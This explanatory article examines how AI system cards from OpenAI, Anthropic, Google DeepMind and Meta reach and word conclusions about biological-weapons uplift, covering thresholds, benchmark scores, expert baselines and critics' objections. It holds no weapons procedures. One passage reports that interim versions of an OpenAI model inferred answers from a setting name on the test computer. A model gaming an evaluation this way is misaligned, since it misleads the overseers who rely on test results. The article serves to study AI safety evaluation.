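# How AI system cards word their conclusions about biological-weapons uplift

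## What is a system card, and how does it reach a conclusion about biological weapons?

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model for safety and what it concluded. Developers test for several dangers, including help with biological weapons, and since 2024 critics have disputed several of their conclusions about that danger. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), for example, OpenAI placed both models below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, but added that they were "on the cusp" of that level. The card also reports that both models scored above the human average on a test of virology troubleshooting, and above the 80th-percentile PhD expert on a test of unwritten laboratory know-how. Critics object that a developer with such scores has no grounds for saying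 that a model cannot help a beginner. Developers answer that doing laboratory work is different from answering test questions. Who is right depends on the steps between answering the questions and doing the work, and on how much evidence the developer has for each step.

### What the conclusion decides

Some developers call a system card a model card or a model report. In-house teams write it, sometimes with results from outside evaluators. The cards look like scientific papers, but *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for what they should disclose, says that teams often write them in a hurry and frequently omit basic details of method (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Readers, including governments, independent researchers and rival developers, use the results to judge how much caution a model deserves.

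The conclusion also affects which safeguards the company applies. Each leading developer has a safety framework, a policy that sets out dangerous levels of capability (capability thresholds) and the safeguards for each one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a new model first goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study. The company's leadership makes the final decision after receiving the group's recommendation.

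If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also write a Safeguards Report on how well they work. Because o3 and o4-mini fell short of the threshold, OpenAI did not have to write a report for them, although it described significant protections it had added anyway.

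### Uplift, novices and baselines

Most of these thresholds concern uplift, which is how much more successful a person is at a task with the model than with only other resources, such as the internet. The size of the uplift depends on the baseline, and developers use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has run trials that used the internet as it was at the time. A model could therefore show substantial uplift against one baseline and less against the other.

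In this literature, a novice has at most basic scientific training, which is still more than a typical person has. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. An expert has professional training in the field being tested.

Experts appear in system cards mainly as the source of the human baseline, the score a developer compares with the model's. The baseline may be an average, a median, a high percentile or the agreed answer of several experts, and the choice can affect whether the model beats it. OpenAI used all four kinds across three tests in the o3 card. On the test of unwritten know-how, the models beat the 80th percentile but fell short of the experts' agreed answers.

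Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI treats any single round of it as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better methods. A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained not to refuse. Testers need it because the version meant for the public often declines dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. On one set of questions about biological threats, OpenAI's release candidates refused every item on operational planning, while the helpful-only versions gave substantive answers.

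### The threshold ladders

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. For biological and similar weapons, Medium meant that a model could meaningfully help experts, and High meant that it could meaningfully help someone with basic training. In April 2025 OpenAI removed Low and Medium, saying they had played no operational part in its work. OpenAI found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which would have been rated Medium under the 2023 framework. The revised framework has no label for that finding, so the headline conclusion is only that o3 did not reach High.

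The framework is changing again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published that September, OpenAI designated a model as Critical for the first time, but for cybersecurity, not biology.

Anthropic's older term, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), refers to a set of protections rather than a grade of danger. These include automated filters that block dangerous exchanges and tighter security around the model's files. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps those protections and ties them to two capability thresholds, for non-novel and for novel weapons, which the company's system cards abbreviate to CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026 and called the change a clarification. The earlier version concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed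 teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, and the newer one concerns whether a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | People with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Adds safeguards against misuse before release, and tightens security |
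| OpenAI: Critical | Experts, or no one, if the model can run the whole process through tools | Develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, for the model alone, produce a regulated or new one | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with catastrophic potential | Keeps protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
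| Anthropic: CB-2 | Well-funded teams that lack a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | Extends such protections to more uses, and advises policymakers on detection and response |

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protections, as the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) explains. For each level, the company sets out how to mitigate the risk and recommends a standard of security. Its Frontier Safety Framework dates from May 2024 and reached version 3.1 in April 2026.

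### From a test score to a decision

A developer that starts with test results and ends with a statement about a threshold makes a chain of inferences:

1. test score
2. capability
3. uplift for a person
4. real-world risk
5. threshold decision

Each link needs its own evidence. For example, a hypothetical model might correctly answer 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions about failed laboratory experiments, while professional biologists average 50.

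The score reflects a capability only if the questions measure what they seem to measure. The developer has to check that the answers were not in the training data or easy to find with a web search, and that the questions resemble the problems people face in the lab. The developer might then write in the card that the score "may overstate practical ability". That caveat is informative if the developer looked for leaked answers and found some, but if nobody looked, it is a guess that makes the model seem less dangerous.

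If a model does have the relevant capability, finding out whether it helps anyone requires testing people rather than asking the model more quiz questions. Suppose a developer recruits 40 students with no laboratory experience and sets them all the same harmless laboratory exercise. Twenty can use the model and the internet, and the other 20 can use only the internet. Nine students with the model finish, compared with seven without it. The difference is ten percentage points, but with groups this small, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 40. The developer could truthfully write "We found no significant uplift", but the trial is far too small to support the broader claim that "The model provides no meaningful uplift".

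Anthropic's evidence varies a lot from one link to the next. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Anthropic's models went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a virology troubleshooting test. Anthropic also gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had a Claude 4 model without safeguards, as well as the internet, wrote much better plans than those with the internet alone. A 2024 laboratory pilot, which used an earlier Claude and basic protocols, found no uplift, but it had only eight participants, and even those without the model did surprisingly well. So the virology test and the planning trial both gave cause for concern, while the laboratory pilot, which came closest to the actual danger, was too small to support much of a conclusion either way.

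Suppose a larger trial of the invented model does find uplift. The danger to the public still depends on whether people with bad intentions can get access to the model, obtain materials and persist through failure. Evidence about that comes from intelligence work and studies of past attacks, and governments hold much of it. The usual reassurance is that "significant barriers remain". This is normally true, but it was also true before the model existed, and readers need to know how far the model lowers those barriers. OpenAI argued more specifically in the o3 card that helping experts carries limited risk because they already have the expertise, but this is a claim about risk that no test score could confirm or refute.

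The last step is a judgement, because the thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" that have no number attached. OpenAI's indicative thresholds inform the decision, but its Safety Advisory Group also weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, agreed with Anthropic that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not reached CB-2, but still asked what higher score would have changed the answer.

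The step from test scores to uplift matters most for the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic call High and CB-1 capability thresholds, but they define both by what a person could do with the model's help. Test scores are much easier to collect than evidence about people. All four biological evaluations listed in OpenAI's o3 card put questions to the model on its own, and none measured a novice working with it. OpenAI therefore needed a further argument to draw a conclusion about novices from those results.

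### Rule-out tests

Developers can sometimes rule out a dangerous capability by using a test that is easier than the dangerous task. For example, a model that could coach a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure should be able to spot ordinary mistakes in a published protocol. If it clearly fails to spot them, it is very unlikely to manage the coaching, and the developer can skip the expensive study with human participants. Passing the test doesn't show that the model could coach a beginner, just as passing a written driving exam doesn't show that someone is ready to drive.

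If a dangerous task requires an easier ability, a model without that ability cannot do the task, while a model with it might or might not be able to. Failing a test therefore rules out the dangerous task only under two conditions. The test must measure an ability the task requires, and some tests don't, because they are harder than the task or about something else. The model must also fail because it lacks the ability, not because of refusals or weak elicitation. Even then, the thresholds for uplift concern a person and a model together. A novice can break a problem into parts, check one answer against another source and come back with a photograph of what went wrong, so the pair may succeed at something the model fails in a single attempt.

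For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. By that standard, the o3 results were mixed. Nearly all the versions OpenAI tested scored below the median PhD scientist on an open-ended test of correcting protocols. That is some evidence against a dangerous capability, but scoring somewhat below a typical PhD scientist is hardly a clear failure. The models had passed the average human score on the virology questions, so those questions could no longer rule out a dangerous capability.

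A developer in that position can build a harder test, run a study with people, or act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did the last of these when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training develop such weapons, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

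## How did the models' scores compare with those of human experts?

By the summer of 2026, the leading models outscored the experts on most of the written laboratory tests in OpenAI's system cards. The clearest exception is an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to correct errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's best model still scored about ten points below the expert baseline on it. How much weight these results deserve depends on the questions, which experts answered them and how the testers scored the answers.

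### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety in 2025. The test has 322 questions about practical virology, and many ask why an experiment failed. PhD-level virologists wrote the questions and reviewed one another's. They covered laboratory methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses, left out overtly hazardous material, and tried to ask about know-how that people couldn't find with a web search.

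Each VCT question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements about it. To get a question right, a test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones. This rule lowers scores, and it can turn a fairly modest difference in accuracy on single statements into a twofold difference in VCT scores. If mistakes are independent, someone who judges single statements correctly 80% of the time would get only about 26% of six-statement questions right (0.8⁶), while someone who is right 90% of the time would get about 53%.

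SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who each answered questions in their own specialties with access to the internet. They scored 22.1% on average, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Because the experts had answered different questions, SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on that expert's questions, and o3 outscored 94% of the experts. The comparison favours the experts, since o3 had to answer questions in all of their specialties.

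SecureBio's Bryce Cai reported in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, had already matched the median virologist. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, so people may have been using a model at the level of a typical specialist for months before SecureBio published a test that could show it.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) considered VCT much more informative about real danger than the other public tests. Their main reason was that it covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by doing and find hard to put into words. They were still wary of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions. VCT also measures only a single exchange, as Cai acknowledged. The model gets one attempt at a question for which a virologist has already picked out the relevant details.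 A beginner in the lab would first have to notice those details and know that they mattered.

### Scores in 2026

In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's filters for biological content switched off. It ran the later version on VCT and on three newer tests of its own. The table excludes refused questions from the scores, as SecureBio did when it compared models.

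| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 | Models that scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half the questions |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of particular concern | 64.7% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
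| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4, which each refused about 16% |

SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile of experts on all four tests. On VCT, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. The 100th percentile means that the model beat everyone in the sample, and a few dozen virologists are unlikely to include the best in the world. Many of the experts also answered only part of a test, and the fewer questions someone answers, the more their score depends on luck. On World Class Bio, one expert did outscore GPT-5.5, but that person had answered only two questions. SecureBio was right not to make much of this, since two questions are too few to measure anyone's expertise.

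Scores rose again over the summer, but not on every test. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model from June 2026, also beat every expert on all four tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. It scored about 54% on VCT and 68% on World Class Bio. In September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 57.8% on VCT, the highest SecureBio had seen. OpenAI reported in the Astra card that Astra did about as well as Sol on the pathogen test but worse on World Class Bio, where it scored 61.6% to Sol's 67.6%.

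Small differences between these scores are hard to interpret. SecureBio reported in April that GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% (±0.6 points) on World Class Bio, while OpenAI gave 59.7% for GPT-5.5 in the GPT-5.6 card. The version of the model, the software around it and the handling of refusals can each move a score by several points. Developers also use different versions of VCT, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out. OpenAI currently runs a set of 350 SecureBio questions, and it used an easier format for the o3 card. VCT scores may therefore not be comparable between companies, or even between one company's current and earlier cards.

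### Average, median, percentile and consensus

GPT-5.5 scored higher than all the virologists on VCT, so the developer's choice of human baseline doesn't affect the conclusion there. The choice can change the conclusion when a model scores higher than some experts and lower than others.

If five experts score 30%, 32%, 35%, 50% and 78% on a test and a model scores 40%, the model is above the median (middle) expert score of 35%. But it is below the average of 45%, which one outstanding expert raises. It is also below the 80th percentile, which is 50% here because four of the five experts scored 50% or less. The developer could truthfully write either "the model outperforms the median expert" or "the model underperforms the average expert".

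For a consensus baseline, the tester takes the experts' most common answer to each question and marks those answers as if one person had given them. If three experts answer three questions and each misses a different one, each expert scores 67%, but their consensus scores 100% because two of the three have the right answer to every question. On a longer test with the same expert scores, a model that got 80% would beat each expert but lose to the consensus. Consensus is usually the hardest of these baselines to beat, although the consensus answer is wrong when most of the experts make the same mistake.

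OpenAI has not labelled its baselines consistently. It described 22.1% as the virologists' median score on VCT in the GPT-5.5 card and as their mean score in the GPT-5.6 card. This matters little, since the models scored more than twice as high. The label on the ProtocolQA baseline matters more. Both cards give a figure of 54%, from 19 PhD scientists with more than a year of laboratory experience, but OpenAI called it the consensus score in the earlier card and the 80th percentile in the later one. Both labels could be right, but only by coincidence. A model scoring slightly below 54% may still beat most of the scientists if that figure is the 80th percentile, and may beat all of them if it is the consensus score.

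### ProtocolQA and the evidence on the other side

ProtocolQA is one part of LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for scientific research. The set's eight categories also include searching the literature, reading figures and tables, and working with biological sequences. FutureHouse meant LAB-Bench to measure whether models can do research tasks, rather than whether they know facts. Each ProtocolQA question presents a published protocol with an error added and describes what went wrong in the laboratory, and the test-taker chooses the fix. PhD-level scientists scored 79% on the multiple-choice version, and o1-preview, a model from 2024, scored 81%.

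Multiple-choice options give away part of the answer, so OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require a short written answer. The models did much worse on this version. None of those that OpenAI compared in the GPT-5.5 card reached the 54% baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, which is equivalent to 47 of the 108 questions, about 11 short of the baseline. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported that result alongside three other troubleshooting tests:

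| Test | Format | Expert baseline | Best of the GPT-5.6 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio virology questions | 350 questions, select all true statements | 31% (80th percentile, estimated) | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions, short answer | 54% (80th percentile) | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 questions, multiple choice | 80% (consensus) | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
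| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions, short answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.0% |

The type of baseline doesn't explain why ProtocolQA is the exception, because OpenAI also used the 80th percentile for two of the other tests. The written format doesn't explain it either, because TroubleshootingBench also requires short answers. For that test, scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves and that are not available online, then described what happened when someone made a mistake, often a subtle one. Twelve other PhD scientists provided the baseline.

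GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the two short-answer tests are close together, at 43.5% and 48.0%. The experts' scores differ much more. If OpenAI's latest labels are right, a strong scientist gets 54% on ProtocolQA and only 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. It makes sense that people do better on ProtocolQA, because OpenAI describes its errors as "egregious" and its protocols as common. GPT-5.6 Sol does not seem to have this advantage on the easier material, and a beginner who relied on it could be misled by mistakes that a trained scientist would catch. This is evidence that the models have not overtaken experts on every task.

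This is weaker evidence that the models are safe. Ho and Berg questioned whether artificial errors resemble the ones people make in practice, and pointed out that anyone with bad intentions could look up the correct published protocol. A rule-out argument would also require the model to clearly fail the test, and a model that fixes more than four in ten of the errors has not clearly failed. The same model scored well above the 80th-percentile expert on TroubleshootingBench, which comes closer to testing unwritten lab knowledge.

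BioLP-bench, another test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, gives a further reason not to rely on any single result. Human experts scored 38% on it and o1-preview scored 36%, whereas on multiple-choice ProtocolQA the model scored slightly higher than the experts. The BioLP-bench experts were graduate students, because the test's author could not afford more senior scientists, so matching them is easier than matching the PhD-level baselines. The author also found that two models could have similar scores on ProtocolQA while one scored twice as high as the other on BioLP-bench. A harder test would explain why people and o1-preview both scored about half as much as on ProtocolQA, but it would not so easily explain this difference between the two models. The tests may be measuring different abilities, even though both are meant to measure an understanding of protocols.

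Models do worst on tests of predicting or designing new biology. OpenAI uses four such tests to judge whether a model has reached its Critical level, which includes helping experts develop new threats, and GPT-6 Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all of them. On the test that involves predicting how mutations change a human protein's function, OpenAI reported a score of 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. These results don't show how the model compares with specialists, because OpenAI set the thresholds mainly from expert opinion and its own judgement, not from experts' scores on the tests. It has also revised such thresholds quickly, lowering one for a protein-binding test from 50% to 30% and raising one for a DNA-design test from 80% to 90% between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below both the old and new thresholds.

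The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined whether GPT-5.5 could give technical help to biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. According to OpenAI, CAISI found no sign of a broad increase in capability over the helpful-only version of GPT-5. This finding doesn't show how much help GPT-5 could already give, but it does suggest that a model can score higher on a knowledge test without improving as much in more realistic scenarios.

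### Saturation

In June 2025 Ho and Berg counted the biological evaluations in recent cards and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the public sets were saturated, meaning they were no longer useful for telling strong models apart. LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark were both largely saturated. On most of the tests that Ho and Berg charted, models had gone from below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it, often with near-perfect scores.

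*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because the questions are public, the team removed sensitive information and asked about knowledge that precedes, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge. One aim was to help researchers develop ways of removing such knowledge from models.

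WMDP can be used to rule out risk from weak models, but Li and colleagues cautioned that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled those in a science quiz. Nearly all strong models now do well on the test, so a developer can learn little from their scores about whether those models pose a risk.

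OpenAI has used the word "saturated" more loosely. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI suggested that the test might be saturated and the difference might be noise. Noise is plausible, since a score of 48% on 156 questions has a margin of error of about eight points. Saturation is less plausible at 48%, unless a large share of the remaining questions have flawed answers or no answer a model could reasonably reach.

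VCT's limit is different. It can no longer be used to compare models with people, because models have already outscored every expert in the sample. It can still rank future models, since Astra's 57.8% is well below a perfect score. SecureBio has moved towards testing rarer knowledge with World Class Bio, but GPT-5.5 outscored nearly all of the experts on that test too.

### Refusals and leaked answers

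When a model declines to answer a question, testers can mark the refusal as wrong, leave the question out, or mark it as correct to get an upper limit on what the model could do. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals marked as wrong and 83.8% with refusals marked as correct. Leaving those questions out would give about 80%. The expert baseline is also 80%, so the model is below, about level with or above the experts depending on how refusals are marked.

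SecureBio compares models by leaving out the questions they refused, which works well when there are few refusals. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on VCT, so its 52.0% needs no correction. But Claude Opus 4's lead on the pathogen test is based on less than a tenth of the questions, and those may have been the easier ones. Refusals can also contain useful answers. In SecureBio's tests of longer tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request, offered a safer alternative, and then supplied much of what the original task required. It earned marks on one task even though every run contained a refusal, so counting those runs as failures would underestimate what a user could get from the model.

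Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, inflates scores. WMDP is public, and ProtocolQA is based on published protocols, so models may have been trained on some of the material. OpenAI wrote the tacit-knowledge questions with a partner and never published them, and it describes its virology questions as "fully held-out". Answers can also leak during testing. While testing Astra, OpenAI found that some interim versions had inferred how many correct options each protein-binding question had from the name of a setting on the test computer, which included the words "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly for that reason.

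However, contamination is a poor explanation for the models' lead over experts. The models beat experts most clearly on the virology questions and TroubleshootingBench, where the developers kept the material private, and fall short of them on ProtocolQA, which draws on publicly available protocols.

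## What did the system cards conclude, and what did critics object to?

Critics have disputed the biological testing behind six releases from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta between September 2024 and May 2025. None of the companies used the words "no meaningful uplift" to state its conclusion.

The closest wording in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) comes in a passage about planning attacks of any kind, where OpenAI reported that o1-preview either refused the most serious requests or answered them too poorly "to indicate an uplift for the threat actors" the testers had in mind. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) uses the phrase "meaningful uplift", but for improvements over earlier models, such as a gain of 21 points over GPT-4o on virology questions. The only weapons with which it says the system "cannot meaningfully assist" are radiological and nuclear.

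The companies judged in their system cards that a model fell short of a threshold, and they gave different reasons. "No meaningful uplift" sounds like the result of an experiment with people, but OpenAI's cards for these models report no such experiment with novices.

| Release | Conclusion about biological threats | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Medium; does not enable non-experts | The work takes hands-on skills that models "cannot replace" |
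| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium, but "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices | Outside experts thought the average novice "would not be fully enabled" |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Below High, but "on the cusp" | None beyond the test results |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Below Google's threshold | Does not "consistently or completely" get users past key bottlenecks |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Meta said that it had tested for biological threats | Meta published no results |
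| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Below the level that requires ASL-3 protections | Scores under Anthropic's thresholds, and a weaker model than Claude Opus 4 |

### o1-preview

OpenAI rated o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini Medium for biological threats, a month after rating GPT-4o Low. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a Medium model, but could release a High one only after safeguards brought the risk back down. OpenAI justified not rating the models higher in a single sentence, writing that creating a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

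Taken literally, this argument means no chatbot could ever reach High, however good its advice, because none can do physical lab work. Yet five months later OpenAI wrote that its models, which still couldn't do that work, were close to High. The threshold depends on whether a model can coach someone through the work. OpenAI's main evidence about that was three multiple-choice tests. It described two of them as "an early indicator" while it developed a laboratory evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

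Luca Righetti examined the three tests in October 2024. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded two of them, but wrote in a personal capacity. He treated them as tests meant to rule out that o1-preview could help a novice in the laboratory. For a test to do that, it had to be clearly easier than giving such help, and o1-preview had to clearly fail it.

**ProtocolQA.** Righetti thought the multiple-choice version was fairly easy compared with real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been good evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. Near-final versions of o1-preview scored about 74%, and OpenAI gave 81% for the final model in the text under the chart. FutureHouse's experts, who could use Google, had scored about 79%, which OpenAI did not mention. The difference between 79% and 81% is about two of the 108 questions, so this is best read as a tie. The model did have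 an advantage over an individual expert, because OpenAI asked it each question 32 times and marked its most common answer, but the result still wasn't a clear failure.

OpenAI wrote the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. OpenAI published no expert score, so outsiders could not tell whether o1-preview's 69% was good or bad. Righetti pointed out that difficult tests often contain errors. Reviewers of one popular benchmark had found that only 43% of its virology questions were error-free. If Gryphon's test had similar problems, he argued, 69% might already match an expert's score.

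OpenAI supplied the missing baselines in the deep research card. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. If OpenAI had kept the same questions, o1-preview was already ahead of roughly four in five experts when it was released. OpenAI had also called o1-preview's result a non-trivial improvement over GPT-4o, which it scored at 66.7%. But the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had reported 69% for GPT-4o, using ten attempts per question instead of 32. On those figures, o1-preview was no better than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated Low, had also beaten most of the experts.

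**Cloning Scenarios** is the only one of the three tests on which o1-preview did clearly worse than experts, scoring 39.4% against about 60%. Each question is about the result of a multi-step procedure for copying and joining pieces of DNA. Experts need special software and between ten minutes and an hour to answer each one. FutureHouse designed the test to measure help for professional biologists, and working out the length of a DNA strand is a different skill from finding out why an experiment failed, so a model could do badly on the test and still be a useful coach.

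OpenAI also used only 33 questions, so 39.4% means 13 correct answers, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Righetti suggested that o1-preview might do better with DNA software. The US AI Safety Institute tried this with several models and found no clear effect on the cloning questions, which counts in OpenAI's favour.

None of the tests met both of Righetti's conditions. He concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview had reached High, and he doubted that OpenAI could either. The evidence supports this claim, which is narrower than saying the model was dangerous.

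OpenAI had other evidence, some of it less reassuring than the three tests. It asked 44 biology experts to compare the models' written answers with some of the best answers experts with internet access had written earlier. The judges preferred o1-preview's answers for accuracy 72% of the time, and 74% of the time they thought its procedures would be easier to carry out in the laboratory. They only read the procedures, so this does not show that any of them would work. In a smaller exercise, six biologists used o1-preview for a week. All of them found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offers, but they also reported that it invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols.

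Outside scientists found problems that support OpenAI's caution about hands-on work. The models sometimes failed to warn of explosion hazards or suggested unsuitable containers for chemicals. A beginner who relied on such advice could get hurt before achieving anything. But these observations were about chemistry, and OpenAI did not connect them to its conclusion about biology.

The most relevant evidence may have been in OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-4o. OpenAI had randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about biological threats with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. According to Righetti, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with the model's help. In the o1 card a month later, GPT-4o alone scored close to zero on long-form questions of this kind. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking. If not, novices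 and the model did far better together than either did alone, and testing only the model could badly underestimate what a novice could do with it. OpenAI did not repeat the novice experiment for o1-preview.

Righetti also noticed that most of the scores in the o1-preview card came from a version that was still in training. The problem was worse in the card for the full o1 model that December. Zvi Mowshowitz found in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the card's tests had not been run on o1. He sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results applied to the released model, but had received no substantive answer two days later.

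### Deep research and o3

Deep research, which OpenAI built on an early version of o3, searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI rated it Medium in February 2025, but no longer relied on the argument about hands-on skills. Instead, it wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and it expected them to reach High in the near future.

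The scores help explain the change. On single-choice virology questions, deep research scored 55% with its safety training and 62% without it, while the human average was 40%. It beat the experts' 38.4% on BioLP-bench and scored 90% on the biology part of WMDP, although OpenAI considered both tests contaminated because they were public. On the tacit-knowledge test, it scored 72% with web access, between the two expert baselines. It fell clearly short only on open-ended ProtocolQA, where it scored 28%, compared with the median expert's 42% and the consensus score of 54%.

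Only one passage in the card gives a reason for stopping short of High. OpenAI consulted a group of experts who had seen the results and made limited use of the system. They thought that "the average novice would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. Full enablement is a higher bar than the one OpenAI described in its own summary, because a model can meaningfully help novices without fully enabling the average one. It might help most of them get much further than they otherwise would, or fully enable a few unusually able ones.

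"On the cusp" of meaningful help and "not fully enabled" refer to different thresholds, and OpenAI should have told readers which one decided the rating. OpenAI could reasonably argue that partial help did not count, because its 2023 framework defined High as assistance that "enables" someone with basic training to create a threat.

Specialists from the company Signature Science also tested deep research on 31 scenarios for designing new threats. They found that it reasoned better than o1 but gave no answers that were both novel and feasible. This result is reassuring about how much the system could help experts with new weapons, but it provides little evidence about novices seeking help with known ones.

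OpenAI repeated the "on the cusp" warning almost word for word in the o3 card in April 2025, but left out the experts' opinion about the average novice and gave no other reason in its place. It also cut the list of biological tests from six to four, dropping BioLP-bench and WMDP. The models had done very well on those two tests, but the tests were public and therefore less trustworthy. The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute had early access to o3 for biological testing, but the card contains no results from either.

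The card's text gives the human baselines but not o3's scores on the last three tests, which appear only in charts. Two of the figures below are Mowshowitz's readings, from *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*.

| Test | o3's result | Human baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions about biological threats | Above 20% in all five categories without safety training; release version refused all operational planning | None |
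| Virology troubleshooting, single choice | Above the baseline | 40% (average) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | About 43% | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | About 77% with web access | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) |

"Above 20%" is an oddly modest description of the first result. Mowshowitz read the chart as showing that the models scored about as high as they could in two of the five categories and nearly 75% in another. OpenAI did say the test was close to saturation, and that the models without safety training seemed able to combine information across the whole process.

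### Did o3 match the experts?

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that most of the companies' reports did not support their claims of safety. He wrote that o3 had done well on the long-form questions and had matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on the other three tests. OpenAI had not explained why it thought o3 lacked dangerous capabilities despite these results, or what results would have changed its mind.

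His description of the scores is right about virology, where every model OpenAI tested beat the human average, but it is too strong overall. On the tacit-knowledge test, o3 beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the consensus. OpenAI's models did not close that gap quickly either. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o3 still had the highest score in August, and no model tested had beaten the consensus.

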